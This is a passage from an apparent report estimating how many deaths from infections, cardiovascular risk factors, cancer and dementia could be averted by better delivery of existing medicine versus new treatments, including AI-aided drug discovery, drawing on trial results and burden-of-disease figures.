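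A phase 3 trial should settle the matter. Gates MRI, the research institute running the trial, reports 20,000 participants aged 15 to 44 at 54 sites in five countries (*Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The trial began in March 2024, and results should come in late 2028. Most of that time is spent waiting for participants to fall ill. Gates MRI has already arranged for the Serum Institute of India to manufacture the vaccine so that production can start soon after approval.

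Two other vaccine candidates, VPM1002 and Immuvac, have done worse. In a trial of 12,717 people in India who lived with a tuberculosis patient, they did not protect against the disease overall, though they gave limited protection against a more severe form, according to CIDRAP's *TB vaccine candidates offer limited protection in phase 3 trial*. A trial of 6,950 African infants also did not show that VPM1002 prevents infection as well as BCG, although Hoffman (2026) notes that problems with the trial make this result hard to interpret. MTBVAC, a weakened form of the human tuberculosis bacterium, is now in a large efficacy trial that enrolled its first participant in February 2025, according to IAVI (2026), the non-profit that sponsors the trial.

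AI could help most by finding a correlate of protection, perhaps a combination of many immune measurements that no researcher would think to test. But finding one requires data from trials in which some vaccinated people fell ill and others did not, and only ten vaccinated people fell ill in the M72 trial. The blood samples from the phase 3 trial may therefore be as valuable as its main result.

### Malaria

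WHO estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024 (Ur Rehman, Nnaemeka and colleagues, 2026, *Efficacy and Response of R21/Matrix-M in Malaria Vaccine*). About 95 per cent of them died in Africa.

The malaria parasite is hard to vaccinate against because it changes form inside the body. An infected mosquito injects a small number of sporozoites, which travel to the liver. Each one that gets there multiplies into thousands of parasites of a different form, which invade red blood cells and cause the illness. Both existing vaccines, RTS,S and R21, produce antibodies against a protein on the surface of the sporozoite. These antibodies have to stop the parasite before it enters the liver, because they don't bind to the form that lives in the blood. A single sporozoite that gets through can cause a full infection, so protection requires very high antibody levels, which fall quickly.

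The last figure below comes from Ur Rehman and colleagues, and the rest come from *Public health impact of catch-up vaccination or additional booster doses* (McCain, Topazian and colleagues, 2026).

| Vaccine and schedule | Period | Reduction in malaria illness |
|---|---|---|
| RTS,S, by age | First 14 months | 50% |
| RTS,S, by age | 4 years | 36% |
| RTS,S, by age | 7 years | 4% |
| RTS,S before each rainy season, with preventive drugs | 5 years | 58% (compared with the drugs alone) |
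| R21, by age | 12 months | 67% |
| R21, before the rainy season | 12 months | 75% |
| R21, after a booster | Following 12 months | 80% |

R21 looks better than RTS,S, but no trial has followed children on R21 for as long, so its protection may also fade. The seven-year figure for RTS,S is so low partly because vaccinated children have fewer infections when young, so they build up natural immunity more slowly and can fall ill more often later. In the fifth year, vaccinated children in the areas with the most intense malaria had more malaria than unvaccinated ones.

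The vaccine can still save children's lives by postponing an infection from age two to age seven, even if the number of infections stays the same, because about three quarters of African malaria deaths occur before the age of five. allAfrica's *Five Years On, Africa Sees Results from Malaria Vaccine* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* that found RTS,S lowered children's chance of dying by an eighth in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi.

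Much of the remaining benefit depends on how countries use the malaria vaccines and on their price. By March 2026, 25 countries had introduced one, but parents have to bring each child back for four doses, and ABC News' *The new malaria vaccine helps in Africa but faces dosing test* (2026) describes the difficulty of completing the course. A deal in October 2026 will cut the price of RTS,S by about 40 per cent to €5.50 a dose, according to allAfrica (2026), while R21 costs $2 to $4. Vaccinating people beyond early childhood may also help. In the SERVAL trial, one round of vaccination across a wider population before the rains cut infections by up to 70 per cent, according to EVI's *One vaccination round before the rains cut malaria infection* (2026).

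Existing tools can still prevent many deaths. Burkina Faso used them to reduce its reported malaria deaths from about 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Reported deaths probably miss many children who die at home, and one year's fall may partly reflect the weather.

New science is also needed to maintain current protection against malaria. Mosquitoes are becoming resistant to the insecticides on bed nets, and malaria parasites in several African countries have become partly resistant to artemisinin, the basis of standard treatment. In November 2025 the drug company Novartis reported that a new combination without artemisinin, ganaplacide-lumefantrine, had cured over 97 per cent of patients in a phase 3 trial.

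### HIV

HIV mutates quickly. Its genome has about 10,000 letters, and it makes roughly three errors per 100,000 letters copied, so about one new genome in three contains a mutation. An untreated patient produces billions of viruses a day. Whatever antibody the patient makes, some viruses will probably already have a mutation that lets them escape it. A vaccine would need to trigger antibodies against the few parts of the virus that can't change without disabling it, and sugar molecules cover most of these.

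Trials of HIV vaccines have been disappointing. *Vaccination with ALVAC and AIDSVAX to Prevent HIV-1 Infection in Thailand* (Rerks-Ngarm, Pitisuttithum and colleagues, 2009) found an efficacy of 31 per cent among some 16,000 people. Gray, Bekker and colleagues (2021) gave 5,400 people either a placebo or a version of the vaccine adapted to South African strains. In the vaccine group, 138 people became infected, compared with 133 in the placebo group.

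HIV is hard to cure because it inserts its genes into the DNA of long-lived immune cells, where they can remain inactive for decades. Drugs stop the virus from copying itself but don't affect these cells, so in most patients who stop treatment the virus returns within weeks. The number of these cells halves about every 44 months, a rate at which a million would take about 73 years to fall to one. A few patients have been free of the virus for years after bone marrow transplants for cancer, but a transplant is far too dangerous for someone who can stay healthy on daily pills.

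UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme, estimates that 630,000 people died of AIDS-related illness in 2024. Of the 40.8 million people living with HIV, 9.2 million were not receiving treatment. Most of the deaths therefore result from gaps in testing and care, although a vaccine or a one-off cure would remove the need for millions of people to take drugs for life. Lenacapavir, an injection that protects against infection for six months, already provides some of the benefit of a vaccine.

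### Hepatitis B

Hepatitis B has an excellent vaccine, but the vaccine can't help the 254 million people who, by WHO's estimate, had a chronic infection in 2022. WHO attributes 1.1 million deaths a year to the virus, more than GBD does, and nearly all of these deaths appear under cirrhosis and liver cancer.

The hepatitis B virus stores its genes in the nucleus of liver cells as a small, stable ring of DNA. Existing drugs stop the virus from multiplying but leave the ring in place, so most patients need them indefinitely. Infected cells also release large amounts of a viral surface protein, which seems to exhaust the immune cells that would otherwise clear the infection.

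Researchers now aim for a functional cure, in which the virus's surface protein and DNA remain undetectable in the blood for at least six months after treatment ends. Some viral DNA may persist in the liver, but the immune system controls it. The leading candidate is bepirovirsen, a short strand of genetic material that binds to the virus's RNA and makes the cell destroy it. *Efficacy and Safety of Bepirovirsen in Chronic Hepatitis B Infection* (Yuen, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which 457 patients received weekly injections on several schedules. On the best schedule, 9 to 10 per cent achieved a functional cure. In January 2026 its maker, GSK, announced that two phase 3 trials of bepirovirsen with more than 1,800 patients had met their main goal.

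Even a perfect cure would avert few deaths at first, because only 13 per cent of infected people had been diagnosed in 2022. If they account for the same share of deaths, curing all of them would avert about 140,000 a year. Their share may be higher, since people often learn of the infection when their liver begins to fail, but by then a cure may come too late.

### Pneumonia and other lower respiratory infections

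No single vaccine or drug could end deaths from pneumonia, because dozens of bacteria and viruses cause it. The pneumococcus caused the most deaths in 2021, about half a million of the 2.2 million from lower respiratory infections, according to GBD. It has over 100 types, and the broadest vaccines cover about 20. When a vaccine suppresses some types, others partly take their place. *Staphylococcus aureus*, which caused another 420,000 of those deaths, has no vaccine despite several attempts to develop one.

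Many victims are old or already ill. Their immune systems respond weakly to vaccines, and an antibiotic may kill the bacteria without saving a patient whose heart and lungs were failing. Preventing some of these deaths may depend more on treating ageing than on a better antibiotic. Among children, though, existing vaccines, oxygen and cheap antibiotics could prevent most deaths.

### Drug-resistant bacteria

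Drug resistance can make a treatable infection untreatable. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators, 2024) estimates that 1.14 million people died in 2021 of resistant infections they would have survived if the drugs had worked. Another 3.57 million died with a resistant infection but might have died even if it had been susceptible. These deaths are already counted in the table at the start of this section or under other causes, such as neonatal disorders. If current trends continue, deaths due to resistance will rise to 1.91 million a year by 2050.

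The hardest bacteria to treat are Gram-negative ones such as *Klebsiella* and *Acinetobacter*. They have a second, outer membrane that keeps many drugs out, and pumps that remove much of what gets in.

#### Finding antibiotics with AI

Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, tested 2,335 molecules to see which stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They trained a neural network to predict the result from a molecule's structure, then used it to rank about 6,000 compounds that other researchers had developed as possible drugs. Of the 99 highest-ranked compounds, 51 worked in the laboratory. One of them, a former diabetes candidate that the researchers named halicin, cured mice of resistant *Acinetobacter*. A similar method later found abaucin, which kills *Acinetobacter* but spares most other bacteria.

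Screening can only find molecules already on a list. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) used AI to design new ones. They generated millions of structures and filtered out those likely to be toxic or too similar to known antibiotics. Chemists then made 24 of the molecules, and seven killed bacteria selectively. In mice, one of the two best reduced drug-resistant gonorrhoea infections and the other reduced MRSA skin infections.

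These four compounds are real discoveries, and current AI is probably much better at finding such compounds than the models that found them. But the published evidence for all four comes from laboratory dishes and mice, so nobody yet knows whether they are safe or effective in people. Many compounds that kill bacteria fail later because they damage the kidneys or liver, or because the body breaks them down too fast.

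#### Why new antibiotics earn little

Patients take an antibiotic for a week or two, but they take blood pressure drugs for decades. Old antibiotics are cheap and still cure most infections, so doctors keep new ones in reserve, especially the best ones, to slow the spread of resistance. If 20,000 patients a year take a new antibiotic at $2,000 a course, it earns $40 million a year, which may not cover the cost of making it and monitoring its safety.

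The US company Achaogen won approval for its antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018 and went bankrupt in April 2019. Even if AI had made discovering the drug free, the company would still have failed, because most of the cost came after discovery. England's health service now pays a fixed yearly fee for some new antibiotics, regardless of how many patients take them. If larger countries did the same, companies would have a reason to develop the drug candidates that AI finds.

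### Delivery or new products?

The number of infectious deaths that delivery alone could avert depends on how well existing medicine would work if everyone received it. If it averted 80 per cent of deaths from infections with an effective remedy and a third of deaths from those with a partial one, full delivery would avert 3.2 + 1.2 = 4.4 million deaths a year, just over half of the total. More pessimistic assumptions of 70 per cent and a fifth give 3.5 million, and more optimistic ones of 90 per cent and a half give 5.4 million.

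For new products, the best available figures assume that health systems remain much as they are.

| New product | Deaths averted a year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis vaccine with 50% efficacy | 340,000 | WHO's estimate of 8.5 million over 25 years |
| Malaria vaccine with lasting 90% protection | 320,000 | 80% of young African children vaccinated |
| New drugs for Gram-negative bacteria | 430,000 | GBD forecast of 11.1 million from 2025 to 2050 |
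| Cure for hepatitis B | 140,000 | Everyone with a diagnosis cured |

Together these would avert about 1.2 million deaths a year, or roughly 2 per cent of all deaths. Gavi's *New “blockbuster” tuberculosis vaccines could save seven million lives by 2050* supports the tuberculosis figure, estimating that vaccines available from 2029 would save 7.3 million lives. The malaria figure overstates what new science would add, because wider use of R21 would save some of the same children. If R21 prevented half of malaria deaths among the children who received it, the better vaccine would avert only about 140,000 more deaths a year.

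The estimates for delivery and for new products can't be added together, because they cover some of the same people. The GBD resistance study compared the two approaches for bacterial infections and estimated that better care and access to antibiotics would avert 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, over eight times as many as new Gram-negative drugs would.

But advanced AI might produce something much better than the products in the table, such as a single cheap injection that gives lifelong protection. This would be far easier to deliver than the existing treatments for tuberculosis and HIV, which require a diagnosis and months or years of pills. The world already gives 84 per cent of children a first dose of measles vaccine. If vaccines against tuberculosis, HIV and malaria reached the same share of people and worked 90 per cent of the time, they would eventually avert about 1.9 million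 of the 2.5 million deaths these diseases cause each year. For HIV this would take decades, because a preventive vaccine would not help the 40.8 million people who already have the virus.

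## Can drugs prevent deaths from smoking, obesity and high blood pressure without behaviour change?

High blood pressure contributes to more deaths than all infections together, and smoking, high blood sugar and excess weight add millions more. Drugs can already lower all four risks, but they work much better against high blood pressure than against smoking.

The death counts below come from the previous Global Burden of Disease round, which ended in 2021, because *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* gives healthy years lost instead of deaths. *Nicotine and the cardiovascular system* cites the counts for blood pressure and smoking. The last two columns come from *Supplementary appendix 3* (2025) to the 2023 paper.

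| Risk | Deaths in 2021 | Safest level | Share of healthy years lost at ages 50 to 69, 2023 | Change in age-standardised harm, 2010–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 10.9 million | Systolic pressure of 105–115 mmHg | 13.3% | −14% |
| Smoking | 6.2 million | Never having smoked | 11.2% | −25% |
| High blood sugar | 5.3 million | Fasting glucose of 4.8–5.4 mmol/L | 9.6% | +6% |
| High body weight | 3.7 million | Body mass index in the low twenties | 8.8% | +11% |

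Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025* (2025) ranks the four risks in the same order by deaths in 2023.

The four counts sum to 26 million, but many deaths appear under more than one risk. Excess weight raises blood pressure, for example. *The global burden of cardiovascular diseases attributable to high body mass index* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) attributes 0.60 million of the 1.48 million deaths from hypertensive heart disease in 2023 to high body weight. GBD also counts all 0.60 million under high blood pressure.

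### How researchers attribute deaths to a risk

Let p be the share of people exposed to a risk, and RR the relative risk, meaning how many times likelier they are to die of a disease than people who are not exposed. The share of deaths from that disease due to the risk, as in the earlier example of polluted air and strokes, is

p × (RR − 1) / [1 + p × (RR − 1)].

*Global cancer burden attributable to tobacco smoking in 2022* gives current smokers a relative risk of 8.96 for lung cancer. If a quarter of adults smoke, the formula attributes 1.99 / 2.99, or 67 per cent, of lung cancers to smoking. The study's more detailed calculation, which includes former smokers, gives 66.9 per cent. If an eighth of adults smoked, the share would still be 50 per cent.

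Blood pressure has no clear line between exposed and unexposed, so researchers divide people into many levels and add up p × (RR − 1) across them. *Global trends and disparities in ischemic heart disease* attributes 4.7 million deaths from ischaemic heart disease in 2021 to high blood pressure, about half of all deaths from that disease. *Global, Regional, and National Burden of Stroke* attributes 4.1 million stroke deaths among people aged 45 and over to high blood pressure. Together these make up four-fifths of the deaths attributed to high blood pressure.

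Treatment could not avert all the deaths in these totals. GBD counts harm from any systolic pressure above 105 to 115, but doctors usually diagnose high blood pressure at 140, or at 130 in the United States. *The global burden of female breast cancer* points out that GBD's definition of high blood sugar also includes people who don't have diabetes. So some of the attributed deaths are among people few doctors would treat. There is also no drug that can lower a 60-year-old lifelong smoker's risk to that of someone who never smoked.

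The relative risks also come partly from observational studies, which can mislead. In *Blood Pressure Control and Mortality Among US Veterans*, a year with systolic pressure between 130 and 139 was associated with a 17 per cent lower risk of death than a year at 160 or above. But a year below 110 was associated with a 29 per cent higher risk, probably because serious illness often lowers blood pressure. Randomised trials are a better guide to what a drug would do.

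### Obesity

After a meal, the gut releases a hormone called GLP-1. It helps the pancreas release insulin when blood sugar is high, slows stomach emptying and acts on the brain to reduce appetite. Enzymes destroy the natural hormone within minutes. Semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity, imitates GLP-1 but lasts long enough for one injection a week. Eli Lilly's tirzepatide imitates both GLP-1 and a second gut hormone, GIP, and leads to more weight loss than semaglutide.

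People on these drugs lose weight mainly because they eat less. The drugs therefore work by changing behaviour, but they remove much of the hunger that makes dieting hard.

#### Do the drugs prevent deaths?

The best evidence is the SELECT trial, which Lincoff, Brown-Frandsen and colleagues (2023) report in *Semaglutide and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Obesity without Diabetes*. It enrolled 17,604 people aged 45 or over who had cardiovascular disease and a BMI of at least 27 but no diabetes. They took weekly semaglutide or placebo and stayed in the trial for 40 months on average.

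| Outcome | Semaglutide | Placebo | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 6.5% | 8.0% | 20% |
| Death from cardiovascular disease | 2.5% | 3.0% | 15% |
| Death from any cause | 4.3% | 5.2% | 19% |

About 106 people had to take semaglutide for 40 months to avert one death. The effect on deaths is less certain than the effect on heart attacks and strokes, because the reduction in cardiovascular deaths narrowly missed statistical significance and the trial's rules then prevented a formal test of deaths from any cause. Participants were also at much higher risk than most people with obesity. Among healthy 35-year-olds, the same relative reduction would avert very few deaths in three years.

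Weight loss explains only part of the benefit. A later analysis of SELECT by Deanfield, Lincoff and colleagues (2025) found that people who lost little weight benefited about as much as those who lost more, and that reductions in waist size accounted for roughly a third of the benefit. The drug may also reduce inflammation or act directly on blood vessels.

The main tirzepatide outcome trial so far, SURPASS-CVOT, compared the drug with dulaglutide rather than a placebo (Nicholls and colleagues, 2025). Dulaglutide is an older GLP-1 drug that already prevents heart attacks and strokes. The trial included about 13,000 people with type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease. Over four years, 12.2 per cent of the tirzepatide group and 13.1 per cent of the dulaglutide group had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes. This showed that tirzepatide is no worse than dulaglutide, but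 not that it is better. Deaths from any cause were 16 per cent lower with tirzepatide. A placebo-controlled trial of tirzepatide in some 15,000 people with obesity but no diabetes should finish in 2027.

#### What happens when people stop

People regain most of the weight after they stop taking weight-loss drugs. Wilding, Batterham and colleagues (2022) found that people who had lost 17 per cent of their weight on semaglutide regained two-thirds of the loss within a year of stopping. West, Scragg and colleagues (2026) pooled 37 studies of weight-loss drugs and estimated that people return to their original weight about 1.7 years after stopping. Their blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar return to their original levels even sooner.

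Many people who start a GLP-1 drug stop taking it within a year. In the records of 125,000 US adults who had started one, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 65 per cent of those without diabetes and 47 per cent of those with it had stopped by then. Cost and side effects such as nausea are common reasons. In the SELECT trial, where the drug was free, 17 per cent of patients on semaglutide stopped because of side effects, compared with 8 per cent on placebo.

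#### How many deaths wider use could avert

Giving weight-loss drugs to every eligible person in the United States who was willing to take them would avert about 42,000 deaths a year, or 1.4 per cent of US deaths, according to a model in *Estimating the lives that could be saved by expanded access to weight-loss drugs* (Pandey, Ye and colleagues, 2024). The model calculates deaths from changes in weight, so the estimate depends on how similar the risk of death is between people who lose weight with a drug and people who were always lighter.

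A rough worldwide estimate can start from the 3.7 million yearly deaths attributed to high body weight. Participants in SELECT had an average BMI of 33 and lost 9 per cent of their weight. That lowers BMI to 30, which removes a bit over a quarter of the excess above 22. The highest dose of tirzepatide led to a 21 per cent loss in its main obesity trial, which would remove a bit over 60 per cent of that excess. If deaths fell in proportion, treating everyone with high body weight would avert between 1.0 and 2.3 million deaths a year. If half of those people got the drug and half of those who got it kept taking it, treatment would avert 0.3 to 0.6 million.

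#### Pills, prices and generics

The US regulator approved a daily semaglutide pill for weight loss in December 2025. Novo Nordisk launched it the next month, charging patients who paid for themselves $149 a month for the lowest dose. The list price of Wegovy, the injected version, had been about $1,350 a month. Patients in one trial lost about 14 per cent of their body weight in 64 weeks on the pill, but they have to take it on an empty stomach and wait half an hour before eating. Eli Lilly's pill, orforglipron, can be taken with or without food. It is also a small molecule, which is easier to manufacture than a peptide such as semaglutide, though patients lost somewhat less weight on it.

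Semaglutide's main patents expired in India, China and Brazil in March 2026, and Indian companies began selling copies that month at a fraction of the original price. US patents last until the early 2030s. Prices could fall much further. Barber, Gotham and colleagues (2024) estimate that manufacturers could profitably sell a month's supply of injected semaglutide at diabetes doses for $0.89 to $4.73.

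Cheap generics matter because a growing share of the deaths is in poorer countries. Sun and colleagues find that between 1990 and 2023, deaths from ischaemic heart disease due to high body weight stayed at about 300,000 a year in high-income countries but rose from 48,000 to 253,000 in lower-middle-income countries. WHO added semaglutide and tirzepatide to its list of essential medicines in 2025 for some patients with type 2 diabetes, but expects that by 2030 the drugs will reach fewer than one in ten of the people who could benefit.

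### High blood pressure

Effective drugs for high blood pressure have been available for over half a century, and a year's supply of a generic can cost a health service only a few dollars. Ettehad, Emdin and colleagues (2016) pooled 123 trials with 614,000 participants. For every 10 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure, strokes fell by 27 per cent and deaths from any cause by 13 per cent.

Most adults with high blood pressure are either untreated or take drugs that don't bring it under control. About 1.3 billion adults have the condition, and WHO estimated in 2023 that 54 per cent of them had been diagnosed, 42 per cent were being treated and 20 per cent had it under control, according to a European commentary on the 2025 US blood pressure guideline. WHO's estimate for 2024 is 1.4 billion adults, of whom still only slightly more than one in five had it under control.

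In the same figures, nearly half of people with high blood pressure never get a diagnosis, because the condition usually has no symptoms. Of those with a diagnosis, 78 per cent start treatment, but only 48 per cent of those treated reach a safe level. Some of the rest forget their pills or can't get them. Others take one drug when they need two or three, and nobody raises the dose.

A better drug would help only at the last of these steps. If a new drug controlled blood pressure in 90 per cent of the people now treated, the share of all people with high blood pressure who have it under control would rise from 20 to 38 per cent. Diagnosing 90 per cent of people with the condition, with no improvement in treatment, would raise it to 33 per cent. Doing both would raise it to 63 per cent.

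Better organisation can achieve as much as a new drug. In a trial in 326 Chinese villages, village doctors with no medical degree followed a simple treatment protocol and gave patients free or discounted drugs and home blood pressure monitors. After 18 months, 57 per cent of their patients had their blood pressure under control, compared with 20 per cent in villages without the programme. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) report that after three years the programme had reduced cardiovascular disease by a third and deaths from any cause by 15 per cent.

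Pickersgill, Msemburi and colleagues (2022) modelled what would happen if every country improved blood pressure control as fast as the best performers have. They estimate 76 million fewer deaths by 2050, or about 2.7 million a year. In a more ambitious scenario, countries diagnose 80 per cent of patients, treat 80 per cent of those diagnosed and control blood pressure in 80 per cent of those treated, so that 51 per cent of all patients have their blood pressure controlled. That would avert 130 million deaths, and neither scenario requires a new drug.

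#### Polypills

A polypill combines several cheap drugs, usually two for blood pressure and a statin to lower cholesterol, sometimes with aspirin. Patients have one pill to remember, and a health worker can prescribe it without adjusting each dose. Three large trials tested polypills: PolyIran (Roshandel, Khoshnia and colleagues, 2019), TIPS-3 (Yusuf, Joseph and colleagues, 2021) and SECURE (Castellano, Pocock and colleagues, 2022).

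| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Length | Major cardiovascular events, polypill and comparison | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyIran | 6,838 villagers aged 50–75 | Advice on healthy living | 5 years | 5.9% and 8.8% | 34% |
| TIPS-3 | 5,713 people at raised risk | Placebo | 4.6 years | 4.4% and 5.5% | 21% |
| SECURE | 2,499 people after a heart attack | Usual separate drugs | 3 years | 9.5% and 12.7% | 24% |

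PolyIran and TIPS-3 mainly show that the drugs work. SECURE is a better test of whether the convenience of a single pill helps, because both groups were supposed to take similar drugs. After two years, 74 per cent of the polypill group and 63 per cent of the comparison group were taking them reliably. Cardiovascular deaths were a third lower in the polypill group, but deaths from any cause were almost equal, at 9.3 and 9.5 per cent. In a trial of this size, the similar overall death rates may be due to chance, and some patients who avoided a cardiovascular death may have died of something else.

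Even so, polypills have been slow to reach patients. WHO added them to its essential medicines list only in 2023, two decades after researchers first proposed them, and companies have little reason to promote a mixture of cheap generic drugs.

#### Injections and new drug classes

An injection that lasts for months would spare patients the daily pill. Zilebesiran uses a short strand of RNA to stop the liver from making angiotensinogen, a protein the body turns into a hormone that narrows blood vessels. In a trial of 394 people by Bakris, Saxena and colleagues (2024), one injection lowered systolic pressure by 14 to 17 mmHg more than placebo after three months, and much of the effect lasted for six months. In a later trial among people already taking several drugs, the reduction was smaller, about 5 mmHg, and not statistically significant. An outcome trial with some 11,000 patients is under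 way. Because the drug acts for so long, doctors can't quickly reverse it if a patient's blood pressure drops dangerously during an infection or after an injury.

Baxdrostat blocks the production of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. It could help people whose blood pressure stays high even though they take several existing drugs. Flack, Azizi and colleagues (2025) found that it lowered systolic pressure in such patients by 9 to 10 mmHg more than placebo after 12 weeks. But it is a daily pill, and doctors have to check patients' potassium levels, so it would do little for people without a regular clinic.

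### Smoking

Varenicline and cytisine weakly stimulate the brain's nicotine receptors, which eases craving. They also keep nicotine from stimulating the receptors fully, which makes a cigarette less rewarding. Cytisine comes from the seeds of the laburnum tree, and doctors in eastern Europe have prescribed it since the 1960s.

Lindson, Theodoulou and colleagues (2023) combined 319 trials of drugs and e-cigarettes for quitting. Out of every 100 people who try to quit, they estimate that the following numbers are still not smoking after six months or more:

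| Method | Still not smoking, per 100 people |
|---|---|
| No drug, or placebo | 6 |
| One nicotine product, such as a patch or gum | 9 |
| A patch plus a faster product such as gum | 12 |
| Varenicline | 14 |
| Cytisine | 14 |
| Nicotine e-cigarettes | 14 |

The best drugs therefore more than double the success rate, but 86 of every 100 people who use them relapse or never stop smoking. If every smoker in the world took one course and eight more in every hundred quit, deaths from smoking would eventually fall by at most 8 per cent, or about 500,000 a year. Repeated attempts would raise that number. But smokers have to want to quit before a drug can help, and many of those who die each year have already smoked for decades.

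#### Replacing the cigarette

Most of the harm from smoking comes from the smoke rather than from nicotine, the addictive substance, so a smoker who switches completely to e-cigarettes avoids most of the toxic substances without giving up nicotine. In a Swiss trial of 1,246 smokers by Auer, Schoeni and colleagues (2024), 29 per cent of those who received free e-cigarettes and counselling stopped smoking for six months, compared with 16 per cent of those who received counselling alone. However, far more of the e-cigarette group were still using nicotine at the end.

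Nobody yet knows the effects of 40 years of vaping, and *Nicotine and the cardiovascular system* argues that nicotine in any form harms the heart and blood vessels. Switching to vaping still very probably lowers the risk of death for a smoker who can't otherwise stop. People who vape but continue to smoke gain much less, and a teenager who would never have smoked gains nothing.

#### GLP-1 drugs and smoking

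GLP-1 drugs also act on the brain's reward circuits, so they might reduce the desire to smoke. Trials so far have had mixed results. Yammine, Green and colleagues (2021) gave 84 smokers nicotine patches with either exenatide, an early GLP-1 drug, or placebo. After six weeks, 46 per cent of the exenatide group and 27 per cent of the placebo group had stopped smoking. Lengsfeld, Burkard and colleagues (2023) tested dulaglutide in 255 smokers who were also taking varenicline, and found no difference after 12 weeks, when 63 per cent of the dulaglutide group and 65 per cent of the placebo group were abstinent. Dulaglutide did prevent the weight gain that often follows quitting. Larger trials of semaglutide are needed to show whether newer drugs work better.

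#### Why no drug makes smoking safe

Tobacco smoke damages the body in many ways. Its chemicals alter DNA in the lungs, throat and bladder, its particles inflame and destroy lung tissue, and it makes blood clot more easily. Smoking caused about 2.25 million cardiovascular deaths in 2021, according to *Nicotine and the cardiovascular system*, so more than half of the people it killed died of something else, mostly cancer or lung disease. A statin lowers a smoker's risk of a heart attack but not of lung cancer or emphysema. A drug that protected every organ would have to repair damage as fast as smoking caused it.

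A smoker's medicine also can't protect other people from second-hand smoke, which kills over 1.6 million non-smokers a year, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026).

Quitting smoking does far more. Regular smokers live about ten years less than non-smokers, according to Our World in Data, and a 50-year study of British doctors found that quitting at 40 regained about nine of those years and quitting at 60 about three. Taxes and smoking bans have led many people to quit or never start, and they affect smokers who would never ask for a prescription. China has the most to gain. *The disease burden attributable to tobacco use in China and its provinces* estimates that smoking caused 2.0 million deaths there in 2023, about a third of the world total. The Chinese state owns the country's main cigarette company.

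### How far drugs can replace behaviour change

Drugs can largely replace behaviour change for high blood pressure. Two or three cheap drugs together often lower it by 20 or 30 mmHg. Eating less salt and exercising more also help, but few people achieve so large a reduction that way. For obesity, drugs now produce the weight loss that decades of dietary advice did not, at least while people keep taking them. For smoking, drugs only make it easier to quit.

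The estimates above suggest that wider use of existing drugs could avert about 2.7 million deaths a year by lowering blood pressure, 0.3 to 0.6 million by reducing weight and up to 0.5 million by helping people stop smoking. Some people would benefit from more than one drug, so the total is probably above three million, or 5 to 6 per cent of all deaths. This is far below 26 million, the sum of the deaths attributed to each risk. Almost all of the reduction depends on medicines that doctors can already prescribe, so only a small part of these deaths can be attributed to a delay in scientific discovery.

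New treatments could still avert more deaths by being easier for patients to keep up. Taking a pill every day for 30 years means about 11,000 doses, as well as regularly renewing prescriptions and paying for them. A safe injection that controlled blood pressure for a year would reduce this to 30 visits, and a lasting treatment for obesity would keep people from regaining weight. If advanced AI found such treatments sooner, slowing its development would mean that some people died whom the treatments could have saved. But clinics would still have to find the hundreds of millions of people who don't know that their blood pressure is high.

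Lifelong treatment also makes patients depend on whoever supplies it. In 2021 Pfizer withdrew its brand of varenicline after tests found a potentially cancer-causing impurity, and smokers in several countries could not get the drug for years. People who had already quit could stay off cigarettes without it, but a patient who runs out of semaglutide or blood pressure pills gradually loses the protection. A war, a bankruptcy or a health budget cut is therefore more dangerous for people who rely on these drugs.

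## What would better treatments for heart disease, cancer and dementia gain?

Cardiovascular disease, cancer and dementia cause just over half of all deaths, about 32 million a year. Many of these deaths happen despite good care, so preventing them depends more on new science than preventing deaths from infection or high blood pressure does. But most people who die of these diseases are old and would soon face other fatal illnesses. Eliminating cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in a rich country.

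### What present treatment can't prevent

#### Cancer

Cancer survival depends mostly on where the tumour starts and whether it has spread. The table shows approximate five-year survival in the United States relative to people of the same age without cancer, based on American Cancer Society figures.

| Cancer | All patients | Found before it spreads | Found after it reaches distant organs |
|---|---|---|---|
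| Breast | 92% | over 99% | 33% |
| Colon and rectum | 65% | 91% | 16% |
| Lung | 28% | 65% | 10% |
| Oesophagus | 22% | 49% | 5% |
| Liver | 22% | 38% | 4% |
| Pancreas | 13% | 44% | 3% |

The last four cancers cause over a third of the world's cancer deaths. They often produce no clear symptoms until they have spread, and by then a tumour contains billions of cells with different mutations. A drug may kill nearly all of them, but the few that resist it survive and multiply.

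#### Heart disease and stroke

Doctors have become much better at treating heart attacks. *Heart Disease Mortality in the United States, 1970 to 2022* (Sara King and colleagues, 2025) found that the age-adjusted death rate from heart attacks fell by 89 per cent over that period. The rate for heart disease as a whole fell by only 66 per cent, because deaths from heart failure and abnormal heart rhythms rose. Some people who now survive a heart attack are left with a damaged heart that fails years later.

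About half of patients with heart failure die within five years of diagnosis. Only about one in ten people whose hearts stop outside hospital survive, even in the United States, mainly because help comes too late. Surgeons can now remove the clot in many strokes caused by a blocked artery, but about 40 per cent of people whose stroke is caused by bleeding inside the brain die within a month.

Progress can also stall without any loss of medical knowledge. Between 2010 and 2017, slower progress against cardiovascular disease held back US life expectancy at age 25 by 1.14 years, far more than rising drug deaths did.

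#### Dementia

Alzheimer's disease, the most common form of dementia, has the weakest treatments of the three. Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that clear amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. In *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues (2023) gave 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's either lecanemab or a placebo. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, and those on the placebo had worsened by 1.66 points.

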